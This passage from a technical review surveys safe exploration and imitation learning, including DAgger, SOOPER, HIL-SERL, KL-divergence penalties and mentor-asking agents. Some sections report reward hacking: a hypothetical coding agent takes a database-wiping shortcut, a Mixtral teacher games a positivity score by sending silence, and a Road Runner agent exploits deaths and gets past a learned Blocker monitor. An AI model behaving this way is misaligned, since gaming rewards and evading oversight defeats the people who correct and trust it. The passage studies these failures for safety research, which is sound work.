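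In a simulation of one such system, behaviour cloning became more accurate on unseen recordings throughout training but controlled the system worse. Sending random commands or no commands eventually worked better than all the learned policies, because neither interfered with the system's natural stability. The researchers designed the system to be difficult, so the experiment shows that a policy can be highly accurate on recordings and still control a system very badly, but it doesn't show that this is common.

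### What a perfect expert never shows

The steering example shows why flawless demonstrations can be poor teaching material. The expert never gets into a situation that needs a correction, so the recordings contain no corrections. They also don't show what lies beyond the edge of the road. A cloned policy avoids the ditch only by copying the expert, and it may have no useful response if a gust of wind pushes the car towards the ditch.

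In Ross and colleagues' Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from well back. The policy trained to copy it sometimes ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there, because the expert had never been in that position and so had never shown how to get free. Thousands more examples of the same jumps did not help.

How much this matters depends on the task. Spencer and colleagues find that behaviour cloning works very well when the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and has plenty of data. They report that the standard test tasks of the time were all of this easy kind, so success on them was weak evidence of how well a method would work in real driving. In the hardest tasks, the learner can't copy the expert exactly and can reach situations the expert never visits, so error growth of order T²ε is unavoidable without more help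 from the expert.

Many real tasks may lie in between, with an expert who occasionally gets into trouble and recovers. For these, Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator to find out which situations the learner gets into, then giving more weight to the expert's recordings of those situations. If near-misses make up 1% of the expert's driving but 5% of the learner's, each recorded near-miss counts five times. If ε is 0.001, T is 100 and the expert can repair any mistake with a loss of 1, plain cloning has a limit of 5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.5, while the reweighted method's limit is of order Tε, or 0.1. The reweighted method needs no further advice from the expert, but it can't give weight to a kind of near-miss that nobody recorded.

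### Disturbing the expert on purpose

If an expert driver never drifts off course, someone can push the car off course so that the demonstrations include recoveries. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple way to do this. While the expert demonstrates, a computer adds a small random disturbance to each command before the machine carries it out. The recording keeps the expert's original command, not the disturbed one.

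Suppose a pilot is holding a helicopter level and the computer tilts it 2 degrees to the right. The pilot tilts it back to the left. The recording now pairs a rightward tilt with a command to go left, an example that an undisturbed flight would never have included. Because the disturbances enter through the same controls as the learner's future mistakes, they push the helicopter furthest in the directions where those mistakes would grow fastest.

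Zhang and colleagues prove that this prevents errors from growing exponentially, even in unstable systems. The error over a run is at most proportional to the run's length times the error on the recordings. The proof assumes that the expert can recover from the disturbances and that both the machine and the expert respond smoothly. It also requires both disturbed and ordinary demonstrations. With only disturbed ones, the learner would see too little of the normal path, because the disturbances keep pushing the expert away from it.

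The researchers tested the method on simulated running robots, with previously trained policies as the experts. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it did about as well as DAgger. On a humanoid, it reliably gave the learner the variety it needed, while DAgger sometimes did worse because its half-trained policies ran so badly. Recording the expert's intended commands was essential. When the disturbances reached about 0.4 on a control scale from −1 to 1, a learner trained on the intended commands improved, while one trained on the disturbed commands failed completely.

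The main safety advantage over DAgger is that the expert stays in control throughout data collection, so no half-trained policy has to run. But the disturbances are still a form of exploration, and someone has to choose disturbances small enough for the expert to correct safely. The smoothness assumption also excludes sudden changes, such as a cup slipping from a robot's fingers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random disturbances may be unsuitable for very dexterous work.

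### Reacting less often

For machines that are stable by themselves, Zhang and colleagues analyse another remedy, which needs no new demonstrations. In action chunking, the policy observes the current state, plans several actions and carries them all out before observing again. Controllers usually benefit from frequent feedback, but chunking helps here because a cloned policy's reactions to its own errors may be what makes those errors grow.

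Suppose a deviation shrinks by 10% a step if left alone, but grows by 20% when the learner tries to correct it. A learner that reacts at every step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 each time, or by almost 1,500 over 40 steps. Now suppose the learner plans eight actions at once and expects the first to remove the deviation, so it plans no further corrections. The deviation grows by 20% once, then shrinks by 10% seven times, which leaves 57% of it. After five such chunks, or 40 steps, 6% remains.

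Zhang and colleagues prove that if the learner carries out long enough chunks of actions, its error over a run stays within a fixed multiple of its error on the recordings, no matter how long the run is. The required chunk length is usually short. The proof also assumes that the learner's plan would be stable if the world worked as the plan implies. In a simulation of a robot hanging up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate. Predicting a long sequence but using only its first action did not bring the same benefit.

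Chunking often suits robot arms because a separate low-level controller holds the arm at whatever position the policy commands. A running robot has no such protection, and chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah because small errors grew between the policy's observations. A long chunk also delays the response to anything unexpected, so even a stable arm could hit a person who steps in front of it partway through a chunk.

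### Experts who see more than the learner

Some demonstrations mislead the learner because the expert acts on information that the learner doesn't have. Suppose a bus driver can see over parked vans, but the camera that records the demonstrations can't. In 100 recordings where the camera sees only a parked van, the driver brakes for a child behind it five times and drives on 95 times. Given only the camera's view, driving on is the most likely action, so a policy that always picks the most likely action never brakes in these situations.

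More recordings won't fix this. Spencer and colleagues note that hidden information of this kind can cause poor performance even with unlimited data. DAgger can keep the errors from compounding, but the driver's labels will still depend on a child the camera can't see. A learner that has only the camera should slow down at every parked van. The driver never had to do that, so the recordings contain no examples of it.

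Ross and colleagues' Mario expert had an even larger advantage. It could read the game's internal state and calculate the exact consequences of its actions, while the learner worked from features of the screen image. The learner trained with DAgger still got through about 70% of an average stage. A learner that observes less than its expert can therefore be useful, but the designers have to check which of the expert's decisions depend on things the learner can't observe.

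### Experts who make mistakes or disagree

Behaviour cloning copies an expert's bad decisions along with the good ones, because it has no way to distinguish them. If a pilot crashes once in 1,000 flights, a perfect copy of the pilot will too. Copying several good experts can also produce a bad policy. If half of the recorded drivers steer 20 degrees left around a tree and half steer 20 degrees right, a policy trained to minimise its average squared error will steer straight into the tree. Roboticists now often use generative policies, which can represent both choices and pick one of them. Simchowitz and colleagues say that this is the usual argument for such policies, and their results suggest that the policies can also help when there is only one expert to copy.

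The 2005 algorithm depends less on a good teacher, because it uses the recordings to learn how the machine responds and the reward function to evaluate behavior. Abbeel and Ng's proof requires only that the first model be accurate for at least one good policy. A few good demonstrations among many bad ones can be enough, and so can bad ones alone if they pass through the right states. The model may even learn more about the controls from a clumsy pilot who keeps overshooting and correcting than from one who never drifts. But the agent still has to fly its improved policy to find out whether it works.

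## How can an agent improve on its demonstrations without new danger?

Flying an improved policy for the first time is itself exploration. The 2016 proposal was to limit this exploration by keeping the agent close to a baseline policy learned from demonstrations, but it is hard to decide what counts as close.

### Adding noise to a safe policy

García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, start with an automatic controller that does a task safely but not well. Their algorithm, PI-SRL, gives the agent a memory of states, each paired with an action. A state is known if it lies within a fixed distance of one in memory, and unknown otherwise. That distance is the average gap between consecutive states when the controller is running.

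The agent first copies the controller. In an unknown state, the controller acts and the agent stores the action. In a known state, the agent repeats the action it stored for the nearest state. On a simulated helicopter that had to hover in wind, this produced a copy that did not crash and needed only about 50,000 stored actions. Recording 100 of the controller's flights instead filled the memory with 600,000 actions, and that copy crashed continually because its small errors carried it into states the controller had never visited.

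The agent then improves the copy:

1. In a known state, it takes the stored action plus a little random noise.
2. In an unknown state, it hands control to the original controller until it is back in a known one.
3. After the run, it discards everything it tried unless the total reward was at least within 5% of the best run so far.
4. From a good run, it keeps each new action that turned out better than expected, and adds the unknown states to its memory along with the controller's actions.

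A small change in the size of the noise, σ, can change the risk enormously. Suppose a helicopter crashes if any command differs from the stored one by more than 0.03, and a flight lasts 6,000 commands. With σ at 0.01, the limit is three standard deviations away, and about 16 commands per flight will exceed it. With σ at 0.005, the limit is six standard deviations away, and the agent will exceed it in about one flight in 85,000. Designers can't tell how risky a given σ is unless they know the crash limit.

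García and Fernández recommend starting with very little noise and raising it until the policy is good or the amount of damage is high. That is sensible in a simulator, where they ran all their tests, but on a real machine the second condition would stop the increase only after the damage had been done.

In the helicopter test, rewards were negative, and the original controller averaged about −78,000 per flight. With σ at 0.0009, the agent averaged about −36,000 over 5,000 training flights and never crashed. With σ at 0.009, it averaged about −15,000 but crashed a few times. The winner of a 2009 helicopter-learning competition earned slightly better rewards but crashed many more times.

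In a parking task, the controller took the long way round an obstacle and scored 4.75 per attempt. An agent with σ at 0.0009 had no collisions in 500 attempts but barely improved. With σ at 0.09, it found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle and averaged 6.1, but had about 79 collisions in the process. At 0.9, it had far more collisions and a lower score.

Whether learning gets safer over time depends on the task. In a pole-balancing test, the reward favoured an upright pole, so each improvement also moved the agent away from failure, and just over half of its failures came in the first third of training. In the parking task, the agent's early improvements brought it closer to the obstacle.

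The method's safety also depends on the conditions in which the agent copied the controller. When García and Fernández tripled the random disturbance to the car's steering, the copied policy kept hitting the walls even with σ at zero. When the starting policy sometimes crashed the helicopter, the PI-SRL agent still learned to hover well, but with more crashes. When the starting policy crashed on nearly every flight, the agent improved but never learned to hover well.

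### Reserving the cost of a retreat

Unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to danger. An unexplored stretch of open sky may be harmless, while an aircraft in a state close to one in memory may already be too low for the controller to recover. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use a more direct test in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent take an action only if a cautious fallback policy could take over immediately afterwards and still finish the run within a cost budget.

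Before each action, SOOPER

1. adds up the cost of the run so far
2. makes a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent takes the proposed action and the fallback controls everything after it
3. allows the action if the sum is below the budget, and otherwise lets the fallback act instead.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the run has cost 6 so far. If the predicted further cost is 3, the total is 9 and the agent goes ahead. If the prediction is 5, the total is 11 and the fallback takes over.

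SOOPER keeps the agent from running out of budget halfway through a flip by reserving the cost of getting out before the agent starts. Suppose that 1 of the predicted 3 is for the action and 2 is for the fallback to finish the run. After the action, the run has cost 7. Even if every new proposal then fails the test, the fallback can finish for another 2, for a total of 9.

As in SPiDR, the pessimism comes from a penalty on disagreement, but here the disagreement is between neural networks that have learned from data what each action does. The networks might predict a further cost of 2.5 on average, and the penalty might add another 2.5 because the agent has little data about that part of the track. The total of 5 fails the test. After more runs nearby, the penalty might fall to 0.5, and the same action would pass with a total of 3.

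The agent tries bolder actions inside this learned model. A simulated run stops as soon as an action would fail the test, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned from there. If a route earns 4 points before failing the test and the estimate for the fallback is 2, the route is worth 6. A route that passes every test and earns 9 is better, so the agent learns to avoid actions that would hand control to the fallback. It also gets a bonus for going where the networks disagree, since data from those places will shrink the penalties.

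Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that average regret per episode shrinks to zero. ActSafe, an earlier method by As and colleagues, guaranteed a good policy only at the end and allowed poor performance until then.

The method's assumptions are demanding. The world must respond smoothly, the designers must know how smoothly, and the networks' range of predictions must contain the truth. The fallback must also avoid harm so well that, from every state, its expected cost is no higher than that of the best policy that respects the budget. A controller that can hover but can't recover from an inverted position would not qualify. The budget limits only average cost, and the method relies on resets. Wendl and colleagues name stricter limits on particular states and learning without resets as open problems.

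In five simulated tasks, they trained the fallback in a simulator with the wrong physics, then let SOOPER learn in one with the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks, and performed at least as well as any other method that did so. They also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. Over five training runs, the car ended up earning about twice as much reward as the fallback without exceeding its cost limit.

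### Practice with a person at the controls

A person can also act as the fallback. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which a robot arm starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and then practises on the real task. An operator watches and takes over when the arm gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from. As in DAgger, the agent learns from these corrections, but it also learns from its own attempts, using a reward for finishing the task.

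The robots learned to assemble a computer motherboard, build an IKEA shelf and whip a single block out of a Jenga tower. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took six. The operators had to correct the robots often at first, but not at all by the end. Afterwards the robots succeeded in every test, though a perfect score in 100 trials, the usual number, still allows a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Robots trained by imitation with about the same amount of human help succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and took nearly twice as long per attempt.

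Luo and colleagues also took parts of the human help away on three of the tasks.

| Training | Memory card insertion | Car dashboard assembly | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, with actions held close to them | 8% | 18% | 72% |

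The last row comes from an older algorithm, DAPG. Its results suggest that keeping an agent close to its demonstrations can be a bad tradeoff when the demonstrations aren't good enough to copy.

For tasks that involved contact, the main protection against damage was a separate low-level controller rather than the operator. It limited how hard the arm could push, so the agent could try random actions safely. This kind of bounded exploration is better suited to inserting a memory card than to knocking out a Jenga block with a whip. For the Jenga task, Luo and colleagues judged live corrections impractical and used only demonstrations.

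The company Physical Intelligence has applied a similar method to much larger models. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They trained it first on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then through practice. The company calls the two sources of improvement coaching and reinforcement.

The robot learns from practice with the help of a second network, which estimates how many steps remain until the task is done. Suppose it predicts 400 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The robot is 20 steps ahead of the forecast, so its action counts as good. If the second prediction is 390, the robot is 40 steps behind and the action counts as bad. The model trains on both kinds of action, each labeled good or bad, and then runs with the label set to "good". An operator's corrections always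 count as good.

The robot practised assembling cardboard boxes in two rounds, each with 600 trials on its own and 360 with an operator's corrections. It ended up folding and labelling boxes successfully about 90% of the time, at twice its original pace. On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Corrections were not always necessary. A robot that had kept folding a T-shirt with its collar facing down folded it correctly 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 trials on its own.

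Newer models may need less practice on each task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that one general model matches the specialist models and can do some tasks that were absent from its training. Robots in everyday use still need some human help. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a robot at a commercial laundry that ran by itself 92% of the time, or all but about five minutes of every hour.

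None of this guarantees safety. A failure usually meant running out of time or spilling coffee, and people reset the scene afterwards. Amin and colleagues call their system's exploration relatively naive because it relies on randomness in the policy and on the operators for new behavior. They consider this reasonable when the policy learned from demonstrations already behaves sensibly. They also found that even experts correct a robot inconsistently, and that corrections help more with large mistakes than with details such as speed.

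### Penalising distance from the starting policy

Language models go through a similar sequence. A model first learns to predict human text, which is a form of imitation, and reinforcement learning then improves it. To stop the model from drifting into strange behaviour that happens to score well, developers commonly subtract a penalty for departing from the starting policy. The model maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

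where π is the new policy, π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two sets of probabilities are:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / π₀(a)), summed over every action a.

Its unit is the nat. For a single choice, the best policy under this objective multiplies each action's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so they add to 1.

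Suppose a coding agent's starting policy takes a shortcut that wipes a database once in 1,000 tasks. The shortcut earns 1 point more than the alternatives, because the reward measures only speed. With β at 0.21, the shortcut's probability is multiplied by about 117 before rescaling, and it ends up at about 1 in 10. The divergence between a policy that has this accident once in 10 tasks and one that has it once in 1,000 is

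0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) = 0.37 nats.

Suppose the agent used to open half of its messages with "Hello" and half with "Hi", and now always uses "Hello". That is a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, nearly twice the divergence from a hundredfold increase in accidents. The harmless change gets the larger penalty because the penalty depends only on how much the probabilities change, not on what the actions do.

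The measure does usefully prevent the agent from ever taking an action to which the starting policy gives a probability of exactly zero, because any policy that takes such an action has an infinite divergence. Total variation distance, another common measure, does not rule these actions out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward. If the reward is faulty, those may be the worst actions, even when the starting policy is perfectly trustworthy.

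### When the starting policy is only an imitation

A later paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell considers an agent whose reward is slightly wrong, so that near-perfect scores probably mean bad behaviour. A penalty ties the agent to a model that has learned to predict trusted people, rather than to the people themselves. The problem is that such a model rarely gives anything a probability of zero.

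An agent can stay close to a good imitation of people and still be far from the people themselves. Suppose the people would never wipe a database, but the imitator assigns a 1 in 1,000 probability to their doing so. An agent that wipes databases once in 1,000 tasks has zero divergence from the imitator, and the people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, but the agent's divergence from the people is infinite.

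Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator can learn what people never do if it is given more data, but only extremely slowly. This imitator considers every computer program that might describe the people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight.

1. Take any program that fits the people's behaviour so far. A slightly longer one behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward.
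2. Until that event, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other.
3. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, the second program keeps at least 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the first one's weight.
4. After the event, the agent can behave as the second program predicts. Its total divergence from the imitator is at most 100 bits, or about 69 nats, however long it goes on.

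The construction resembles the world that changes after the fourth dive, except that here the person might change. Spread over a million actions, 69 nats is 0.00007 nats per action, which would look like almost perfect imitation. Extra training data helps only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues show that this effect grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They point to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

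They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy of the model played a student and another a teacher, and the teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the teacher's total divergence in each conversation to either 10 or 20 nats.

The teacher learned to send empty messages, which tended to get empty replies. The scoring system treated an empty reply as neutral and gave it half marks. Starting this pattern used much of the budget, but continuing it used almost none, because the original model also assigns a high probability to a silent conversation staying silent. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher even changed its line spacing to fit in more empty messages. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat one 89% of the time.

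A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the starting policy would do in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. When they made the conversations longer without raising the total budget, the silence was at least as frequent. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per word.

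It is less certain how far this applies to real systems, because the proof shows that a harmful policy exists within the limit, not that training would find it, and the ideal imitator it describes is not computable. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not confirm one step of their argument, that policies with near-maximal reward are simple. Silence was easy to sustain, but not because it was optimal. They did demonstrate the narrower but still important result that an agent penalized for divergence can settle into a simple, bad habit while incurring only a small, one-time penalty.

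A cost budget like SOOPER's limits harm directly, but somebody has to define the harm and supply a fallback. Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the divergence penalty and changing the imitator. Their imitator considers several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Cautious imitator |
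|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive old records | 70% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Leave them alone | 30% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Delete them | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Two of the three models give zero probability to the person deleting the records, so the agent can't delete them either. The cautious probabilities add up to only 70%, and the imitator uses the remaining 30% to ask for help. If one of the plausible models describes the person correctly, any agent close to this imitator is at least as close to the person. Nobody has found a practical way to compute such an imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because every model in the group might leave out the same possibility.

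## When should an agent ask for help instead of trying something?

An imitator that asks for help whenever its models of a person disagree needs a mentor, meaning a person or trusted system that an agent can ask for an action while it is learning. DAgger consults its expert on a schedule. Other agents decide when to ask, and they have to ask less often as they learn, because a mentor who is needed at every step could do the task instead.

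### Asking when there is much to learn

Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee as an alternative to the curious agents that they proved are doomed. Like AIXI, it is an idealised Bayesian agent, but it also has a prior over the policies its mentor might be following. At each step, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward or lets the mentor act. The probability that it defers depends on the expected information gain, which is how much it expects its beliefs to change if the mentor takes over.

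If Mentee has two equally likely hypotheses and the mentor's next action will show which is correct, the expected information gain from deferring is 1 bit. If Mentee is already 99% sure of one hypothesis, the expected gain is at most 0.08 bits, so this reason for deferring is only about a twelfth as strong.

Some skills take the mentor more than one step to demonstrate, so Mentee considers takeovers of every length. One-step takeovers get half the total weight, two-step takeovers a sixth, three-step takeovers a twelfth, and so on. If a ten-step takeover looks informative, the probability of deferring stays higher for ten steps, so the mentor may be able to finish the manoeuvre.

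Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor shrinks to zero. An agent that starts with 100 bits of uncertainty can expect to learn at most 100 bits in its lifetime, so it can't keep finding occasions when it expects to learn another bit. They also prove that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. Once Mentee has nothing more to learn from watching the mentor, it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor would get, so it would notice if its own plan got less and change the plan.

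Mentee can also surpass its mentor. It did best of the agents on the grids with traps. There it deferred on about 6.7% of steps and earned more than its mentor, who avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random.

The guarantee has the same gap as asymptotic optimality, because it compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's current state, even if Mentee has already crashed. Information gain is also an imperfect guide to danger. Mentee might defer to learn which of two equally safe landing pads the mentor prefers, then attempt a low flip without asking because it is almost sure of the result, but mistaken.

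### Asking until an action is known to be safe

The agent in Kosoy (2019), *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, checks for danger before every action. It has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both how the world works and how the mentor behaves in it. The mentor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability. The agent then follows these steps:

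1. Pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by current beliefs, and adopt the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, check all the hypotheses that remain possible. If the mentor would never take this action under one of them, let the mentor act instead.
3. Update the beliefs after every step, and discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.
4. After a fixed number of steps, pick a hypothesis again.

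Without the second step, this is essentially Thompson sampling, which drives agents into traps. With it, the agent can safely become better than its mentor. Suppose a pilot enters a flip gently 95% of the time and sharply 5% of the time, and the sharp entry scores higher. Once the agent has seen one sharp entry, it knows that the action doesn't lead to a trap and can use it on every flight. After 60 delegated flips, there is about a 95% chance that the agent has seen at least one.

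Kosoy proves limits on regret and delegation in terms of the agent's horizon, H, which is roughly how many steps ahead it cares about. Regret grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4), and the number of delegations typically grows no faster than H^(1/4). If H is 100 million, H^(3/4) is 1 million, which is 1% of the maximum reward, and H^(1/4) is 100.

However, both limits also grow with the number of hypotheses to at least the power 1.5, so having 100 hypotheses multiplies them by at least 1,000. With that factor included, the regret limit guarantees nothing until the horizon reaches about a trillion steps. There is also a small probability that the agent discards the true hypothesis by bad luck and then enters a trap. The result requires a finite number of states so that the agent can eventually learn about each one, but a real helicopter almost never returns to exactly the same position, speed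 and wind.

### Why asking too little is fatal

An agent that never sees the same situation twice has to apply the mentor's answers to similar situations. This relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. If the agent uses the mentor's action from one situation in another, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the right action by at most L times the distance between the situations. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes these chances, because in reality people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

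Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption is not enough. In the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as runs get longer, even if the mentor never would.

For example, the situations might be numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, with L equal to 1 and a run of a million steps. The range is split into 10,000 equal sections, and in each one a coin toss decides which of two actions is completely safe. The other action's risk rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, which is as fast as local generalisation allows. Because the risk returns to zero at every edge, the agent can't use an answer from one section to work out which action is safe in the next.

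If the agent asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored. It can only guess there, so it will be wrong on about 450,000 steps, and each mistake carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. No single mistake is very dangerous, but the agent has no way to stop making them. Asking 10,000 well-placed questions would solve this world, but another world could have more sections.

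### From harmless mistakes to dangerous ones

That world is hopeless because the mentor's choices follow no pattern. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if all mistakes were harmless. A simple example is "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance", where only the distance is unknown. Under this assumption, the agent's total extra chance of catastrophe and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero as runs get longer.

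*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* did not settle whether such an agent could also earn high reward. Its sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proves in three steps that it can.

1. **Learning from fewer answers.** Start with a learner that predicts the mentor's action and hears the right answer after every prediction. Suppose it makes at most 5 mistakes in total. If it instead hears the answer on a random 10% of steps, it makes at most about ten times as many, or 50.
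2. **Limiting the harm from each mistake.** Before acting on a prediction, the agent finds the most similar situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. If that situation is too far away, the agent asks again and does what the mentor does. With L at 0.1 and a permitted distance of 0.01, a wrong action adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe, so 50 mistakes add at most 5 percentage points.
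3. **Turning safety into reward.** The agent never observes what counts as a catastrophe, so it behaves in the same way under every definition, and its safety guarantee covers all definitions that satisfy local generalisation. One can therefore choose a definition that counts drifting into states the mentor would probably have avoided. Since the agent rarely does this, it ends up in states about as good as the mentor's and earns nearly as much.

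The second step compares only situations with the same action. The agent can't learn from a record of the mentor braking near a cyclist whether swerving there would be safe.

This guarantee is stronger than Mentee's because it compares two separate runs from the same start. If the mentor would have gone to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret includes the whole difference. But the theorem guarantees only that the agent will nearly match its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible performance with a mediocre mentor.

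### How many questions is "fewer"?

The limits on regret and on the number of questions both grow as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a run of a million steps gives the following:

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Growth term | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
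| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% |

With ten numbers, the share would not fall to 1% until the run reached 10⁴⁴ steps. The agent needs answers spread throughout the space of situations, and halving the permitted distance doubles the number of answers needed along a line but multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions. The safety guarantee also weakens, because the limit on the extra chance of catastrophe shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), which is still 0.53 after a million steps with ten numbers.

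Recorded data could help, since the agent in the proof starts with none and learns only by asking. According to the paper, the algorithm also isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of the distance between situations. An X-ray of a 3-millimetre spot may look almost identical to one of a 3.1-millimetre spot. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 millimetres, this measure must place the two images far apart, or the agent will confidently apply the wrong answer. Building a reliable detector of unfamiliar situations remains an open problem.

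### Letting the mentor decide when to step in

An agent doesn't need to recognise danger if a mentor watches its every action. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this approach on three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe, and the agent received a penalty each time. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over, with the game running at full speed.

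The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, and as shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker oversaw them, the agents caused none in either game and still learned to play well.

Penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them was not enough. In Pong, an agent that had mastered the game kept forgetting to avoid the bottom of the screen. Its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

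The Blocker failed in Road Runner, where it was supposed to stop the agent from dying on the first level. The agent could collect more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the level. After 16 million frames, the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had apparently not learned to recognise danger there, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the Blocker. Deaths then fell by a factor of 20, to one in 10,000 frames.

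The human labour required is

time per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × examples needed.

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. A more careful agent therefore makes the Blocker harder to train. For a game in which dangerous ledges are spread across many rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year of watching. They suggest, among other remedies, that the person take a break while the agent is in familiar territory, but this again requires a detector that never misses a new danger.

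The teacher can save time if the agent reports what it expects to achieve. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison proposed in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (2011) that the agent should announce its expected reward before each attempt. The teacher demonstrates only if the agent expects much less than the teacher could earn. If the teacher can earn 10 points and the agent expects 4, the agent probably doesn't know that a better way exists, and a demonstration will help. If the agent expects 15, the teacher waits, because the agent will learn from earning less than it expected.

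This rule uses few demonstrations, but it assumes that the agent can safely do worse than it forecast. Walsh and colleagues' student can, because it starts again after each attempt. When a crash could destroy the agent's helicopter, an unrealistically high forecast is a reason for the teacher to step in, because the agent is about to rely on a false belief.

Some robots now rely on a second learning system to decide when they need help. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), an intervention agent decides when to interrupt the robot, what to do instead and when to hand back control. It learns alongside the robot, so the operator remains as a backup. *UniIntervene++* points out that most earlier methods, including HIL-SERL, leave the operator to watch the robot and judge when to take over. ThriftyDAgger is an exception, because it bases the decision on how unfamiliar and risky a situation is.

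### Do language-model agents know when to ask?

A language-model agent can ask a question in plain words, but only if it notices that it needs to. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removes or obscures three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. A database task might ask about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents had a tool for asking a simulated person questions, and they had to resolve every gap to solve a task. The table shows how often leading models from early 2026 succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

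| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, must ask | Programming tasks, all facts given | Programming tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

Even Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the database tasks, asked about only 61% of the gaps. At that rate, an agent facing four gaps would ask about all of them only 14% of the time.

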